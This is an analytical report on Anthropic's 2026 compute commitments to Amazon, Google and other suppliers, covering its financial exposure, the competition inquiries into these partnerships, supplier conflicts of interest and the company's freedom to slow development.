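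### What Amazon and Google gain

Anthropic is already a large part of Amazon's future cloud sales. Its $110 billion minimum equals about 19 per cent of the roughly $578 billion of orders that AWS had signed but not yet fulfilled at the end of September. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Google's equivalent backlog is in the "hundreds of billions" and includes the Anthropic contract without showing it separately.

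Neither Alphabet nor Amazon depends on Anthropic to stay in business. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the average yearly minimums at 4.1 per cent of Alphabet's total revenue and 1.5 per cent of Amazon's. Losing Anthropic would hurt their cloud growth and share prices much more than their ability to pay their bills.

The chip businesses may gain more than these percentages indicate. Anthropic has committed to use Amazon's Trainium chips for a decade, and Amazon says the two companies' engineers now talk almost daily. Google gains a wider market for its TPUs. The Fluidstack sites put them in buildings that Google does not own, whereas US Federal Trade Commission staff had described the chips as available only through Google's own cloud. The amount either chip business makes from Anthropic is not public.

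Lichtenberg estimated Amazon and Alphabet's combined paper gain on their Anthropic shares at roughly $260 billion at the listing price. From January to September, Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its holdings in private companies, mostly from Anthropic. Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake.

These gains depend heavily on valuation. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. The rise in their value also counts as a loss for Anthropic, which recorded a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion over nine months.

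Amazon and Google can therefore make money when Claude takes customers from their own models. They are also protected if Claude does badly. Google has Gemini, which can use TPUs that Anthropic no longer needs. Amazon has its Nova models and does business with OpenAI, so it can benefit if customers leave Claude for ChatGPT. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers might give priority to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".

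### The rest of the $895 billion

Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon and Google make up about 26 per cent of the $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases that it disclosed on 2 November. Nearly all of that total is for compute and infrastructure.

Earlier totals were much lower. In September, Reuters reported roughly $518 billion, and The Information separately arrived at $517 billion. A month later, Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the TPU and GPU contracts in the October filing at about $800 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of contracts from the same filing to the TPU purchases planned for 2028 to 2031 and got only $542 billion to $567 billion.

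Much of the difference seems to come from what each total includes. The October minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, plus the Broadcom leases and the SpaceX maximum, total $551 billion. The later TPU purchases raise that to between $676 billion and $701 billion, and data centre leases and smaller suppliers could plausibly account for the rest of Downing's figure. The November total excludes the later TPU purchases, so it is not a simple update of the $800 billion.

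New contracts also raised the total. In July, Cape Fear Advisors described a SpaceX agreement worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years. By late October, the maximum had reached $120.5 billion.

SpaceX supplies Nvidia GPUs, and its contracts are much easier to leave than Amazon's or Google's. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic may never spend most of the $120.5 billion. Microsoft's contract has a minimum of $44.9 billion from November 2026 to mid-2033, but Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. AMD will supply up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs from the first half of 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). AMD is also investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

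## Whether two clouds make Anthropic less dependent

By its listing in November 2026, Anthropic had compute contracts with SpaceX, Microsoft and AMD as well as with Google and Amazon. The company says using several suppliers helps it get more capacity, match each job to a suitable chip and keep Claude running when one supplier has trouble. Having several suppliers can also give a buyer bargaining power, though few buyers would say so while negotiating.

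### Capacity, chips and bargaining power

The capacity argument has the most evidence. As FTC staff noted, Amazon told investors in October 2024 that nearly every company had less AI capacity than demand, mainly because of a chip shortage. Microsoft had described similar limits that July. Two years later, even contracts with both Google and Amazon did not give Anthropic enough capacity, and it spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term capacity in one quarter. Bishop (2026), in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, found that more of the money in the October filing would go to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft. Anthropic would almost certainly have grown more slowly with only one of its two original clouds.

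Anthropic's gain from matching jobs to chips is harder to judge. Trainium2 and Google's Ironwood balance memory and arithmetic differently, so each probably suits some work better, but Anthropic has not published what any job costs on either. The record on resilience is mixed. Claude stayed online through the AWS outage of October 2025, but running it on several platforms had made that summer's faults harder to diagnose.

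Confidential documents read by FTC staff offer some evidence on bargaining power. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips. Another feared falling behind in generative AI if it waited for its own models to mature. Some partners received discounts much larger than certain publicly advertised ones. The staff removed the companies' names, and some of this may concern Microsoft and OpenAI, but a developer that two chip designers want as a showcase customer is in a good position to negotiate.

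That position is strongest before the developer signs a contract. Anthropic's minimum spending is fixed until 2033 with Google and until 2036 with Amazon, so it can now bargain only over new contracts and any spending above those minimums.

Anthropic is better prepared than most developers to move work from one cloud to another. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later, according to the FTC staff. Anthropic has already done much of the work such a move requires, because Claude runs on both Google's and Amazon's chips. But the other supplier would also need free machines, and it may have none when chips are scarce.

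### One supplier or a small group

Losing either Google or Amazon would probably hurt Anthropic less today than it would have in 2023, but Anthropic still depends on the few companies that can supply compute at the scale it needs. FTC staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of both money and computing for the developers in their study. The staff were not sure that a developer could get either without accepting the other terms of a partnership.

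Much the same group of companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement as part of Anthropic's listing, Lichtenberg reported: Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. TSMC manufactures advanced chips for several competing designers, so problems at its factories could reduce supplies from more than one of Anthropic's vendors at once.

Buying capacity from SpaceX, which has its own AI business, makes Anthropic less dependent on the two clouds but adds a different risk. Zinner put Anthropic's spending with SpaceX at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the average annual minimums for Google and Amazon combined. Either side will soon be able to cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can leave cheaply but could also lose a great deal of capacity in three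 months.

### The competition inquiries

The FTC opened its study in January 2024 by ordering Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information. Its chair, Lina Khan, wanted to know whether the cloud companies required cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for their investments, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024).

The FTC staff published their report a year later. Besides the spending commitments and the restrictions on developers, they found that the cloud companies received a lot of private information. One company called its partnership a "crystal ball" for seeing what AI infrastructure developers would need. At least one saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. The staff thought three things needed watching: other developers' access to computing and talent, the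 cost of changing cloud provider, and how cloud companies might use what they learned. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

Two commissioners disagreed with part of the report. Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, stressed in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. Ferguson became the agency's chairman that same month. In August, the law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance under the Trump administration was still uncertain.

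The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, could investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic further only if it counted as a merger under British law. That required Amazon to have at least "material influence" over Anthropic. It also required either that Anthropic's British turnover exceed £70 million or that the two companies together account for at least 25 per cent of the supply of some product or service in Britain. On 27 September 2024 the CMA decided that the partnership met neither of these size tests, so it never ruled on whether Amazon had material influence, which Amazon had consistently denied.

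According to the CMA, a cloud company without votes can gain influence through a contract for compute, or one for selling a developer's models, if the developer becomes so dependent that the cloud company can affect its commercial policy. Amazon also had a right to hear first about any potential change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. The right did not let Amazon block a sale, but it might discourage other bidders.

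The CMA opened its formal inquiry into Google's partnership on 24 October 2024 and decided on 19 November that this one did not qualify for investigation either, according to its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). In both cases the CMA ruled only on its power to investigate, not on whether the partnership was good or bad for competition. Anthropic's sales have grown so much since then that it would very probably pass a £70 million turnover test today.

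The US Justice Department went further in a separate case. After a court found that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, the department proposed that Google be made to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It later dropped the proposal, saying a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing market, and instead asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

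Khan, by then out of office, returned to the subject in the week of Anthropic's listing. Lichtenberg reported that she told Axios the big technology companies' stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. In *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back*, the columnist Siegler (2026) thought it remarkable how few people were discussing the size of those stakes.

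Two years earlier, after the British decision, an Amazon spokesperson had answered this kind of criticism by saying that by investing in Anthropic, Amazon was helping "to spur entry and competition in generative AI", according to Computing's *CMA clears Amazon’s £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic*. That is a fair point about the early years, when Amazon's money helped build a strong competitor to Google's and Amazon's own models. But it does not address Khan's objection, which is about how a company will treat a competitor it partly owns and also supplies.

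### Suppliers that are also competitors and sales channels

In its prospectus, Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as at once investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors, and called the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate", according to Lichtenberg.

The most serious problem would arise in a shortage, when Google might have to choose between giving chips to Anthropic and keeping them for Gemini. Amazon would face similar choices. Even if a supplier's conduct let Anthropic end the contract, ending it would not get Anthropic any chips.

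Another conflict concerns information. Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on the platforms they run, and may learn things about its operations that help their competing products. But during the FTC study, The Information reported that neither Google nor Amazon had access to Claude's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they may not be able to copy Claude. Microsoft did have access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4.

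Anthropic has also come to rely much more on the clouds for sales. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or nearly $15 billion of about $33.3 billion, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Lichtenberg, citing Bloomberg, noted that Anthropic's fees to the cloud companies rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year. While Anthropic was adding compute suppliers, it was also handing more of its customer relationships to three companies that sell their own models.

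The partnerships can also restrict how a developer sells its models. At least one partnership the FTC staff studied effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. The staff did not say whether this was one of Anthropic's partnerships.

On the other hand, a customer can change clouds without giving up Claude. In April 2026, Claude was the only leading model available on all three major clouds, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. That month's agreement with Amazon let AWS customers use Anthropic's full Claude Platform through their existing accounts. Amazon and Google have little reason to damage Anthropic, because they earn fees when Claude sells and hold Anthropic shares worth about $300 billion.

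Google and Amazon cannot outvote Anthropic's management. A company organised by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's filing.

An episode in June 2026 suggested that a partner can cause trouble even without voting rights. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported that the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 because of concerns that users could bypass its safeguards. The Information reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the crackdown. The commentator Michael Parekh, in *'Then There Were Two'*, took Amazon's warning as a sign that the partners compete more sharply than they appear to. Amazon may instead have been worried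 about safety, since it sells Anthropic's models to its own customers. Nothing published shows that Jassy's concerns caused the controls.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Zinner found in the October filing that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic said this was because revenue had grown faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered. The same effect would work against it in a downturn. If compute costs equal 55 per cent of revenue and stay fixed while revenue falls by 45 per cent, they will equal all of the remaining revenue.

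Anthropic uses most of this compute for research. Downing put the compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion and said less than a third went to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave the cost of serving customers as $2.4 billion, which is consistent with Downing's account. His figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, is more than Downing's whole bill, so it may include other research costs. Revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion, nearly seven times the cost of serving customers. In a bad year, Anthropic could do less research, but it would still have to pay for much of the capacity.

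At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than 5 per cent of its minimum commitments to Amazon and Google. About 80 per cent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reported that Anthropic was offering discounts to customers who agreed to fixed minimums over several years.

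Customers pay attention to the competition. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered this disappointing for a company that had been growing much faster, and blamed complaints about several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, among other things.

Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand at Anthropic before the listing, enough to pay the average minimums to Google and Amazon for nearly five years without any sales. But Anthropic's total commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion. Even spread over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts, notably with SpaceX, but it told investors that it would have to grow rapidly to pay for the rest and that it expected growth to slow.

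Mowshowitz put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and wrote that it would need more. The events of 2026 support him, since the third-quarter loss came partly from having too few machines. So far, ordering too little has been more expensive than ordering too much. The risk of having ordered too much will come later, as more of the capacity arrives from 2027 onwards and Anthropic has to find customers for it.

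### Freedom to slow down or refuse business

Just weeks before Anthropic filed to go public, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing for slower development of the most advanced AI models, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic does not plan to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, who writes often about AI safety, concluded from the filing that the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it but wanted its other proposals for "Pacing the Frontier" to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own AI research. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was understating the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

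Other critics said that being a public company would test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Amodei said at the listing that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. Anthropic's legal form gives that claim some support, because a public benefit corporation must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, which for Anthropic is developing AI responsibly.

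Little has been published on whether the contracts with Google and Amazon make it harder for Anthropic to slow down. The accounts suggest that it could have afforded a short pause in early 2026. Its sales of existing models were well above its whole compute bill, including research, so it could have stopped training new ones for a while and still paid its suppliers. Keeping its customers would have been harder once a rival released a better model. Competition therefore probably limits Anthropic more than the contracts do, although the contracts will matter more as the payments grow.

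A slowdown could also delay some of Anthropic's funding, because Google's remaining money depends on revenue targets and Amazon's on capacity milestones. The decision to pause would rest mainly with the founders. Mowshowitz says they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the employees support them. He regards the trust as a sound governance body but not really a safety one.

Anthropic has shown it will turn down some business. It resisted the Pentagon's use of its AI for autonomous weapons, and Semafor judged that most of its fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. The export controls on Fable 5 were more awkward because they kept an important product off the market while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.
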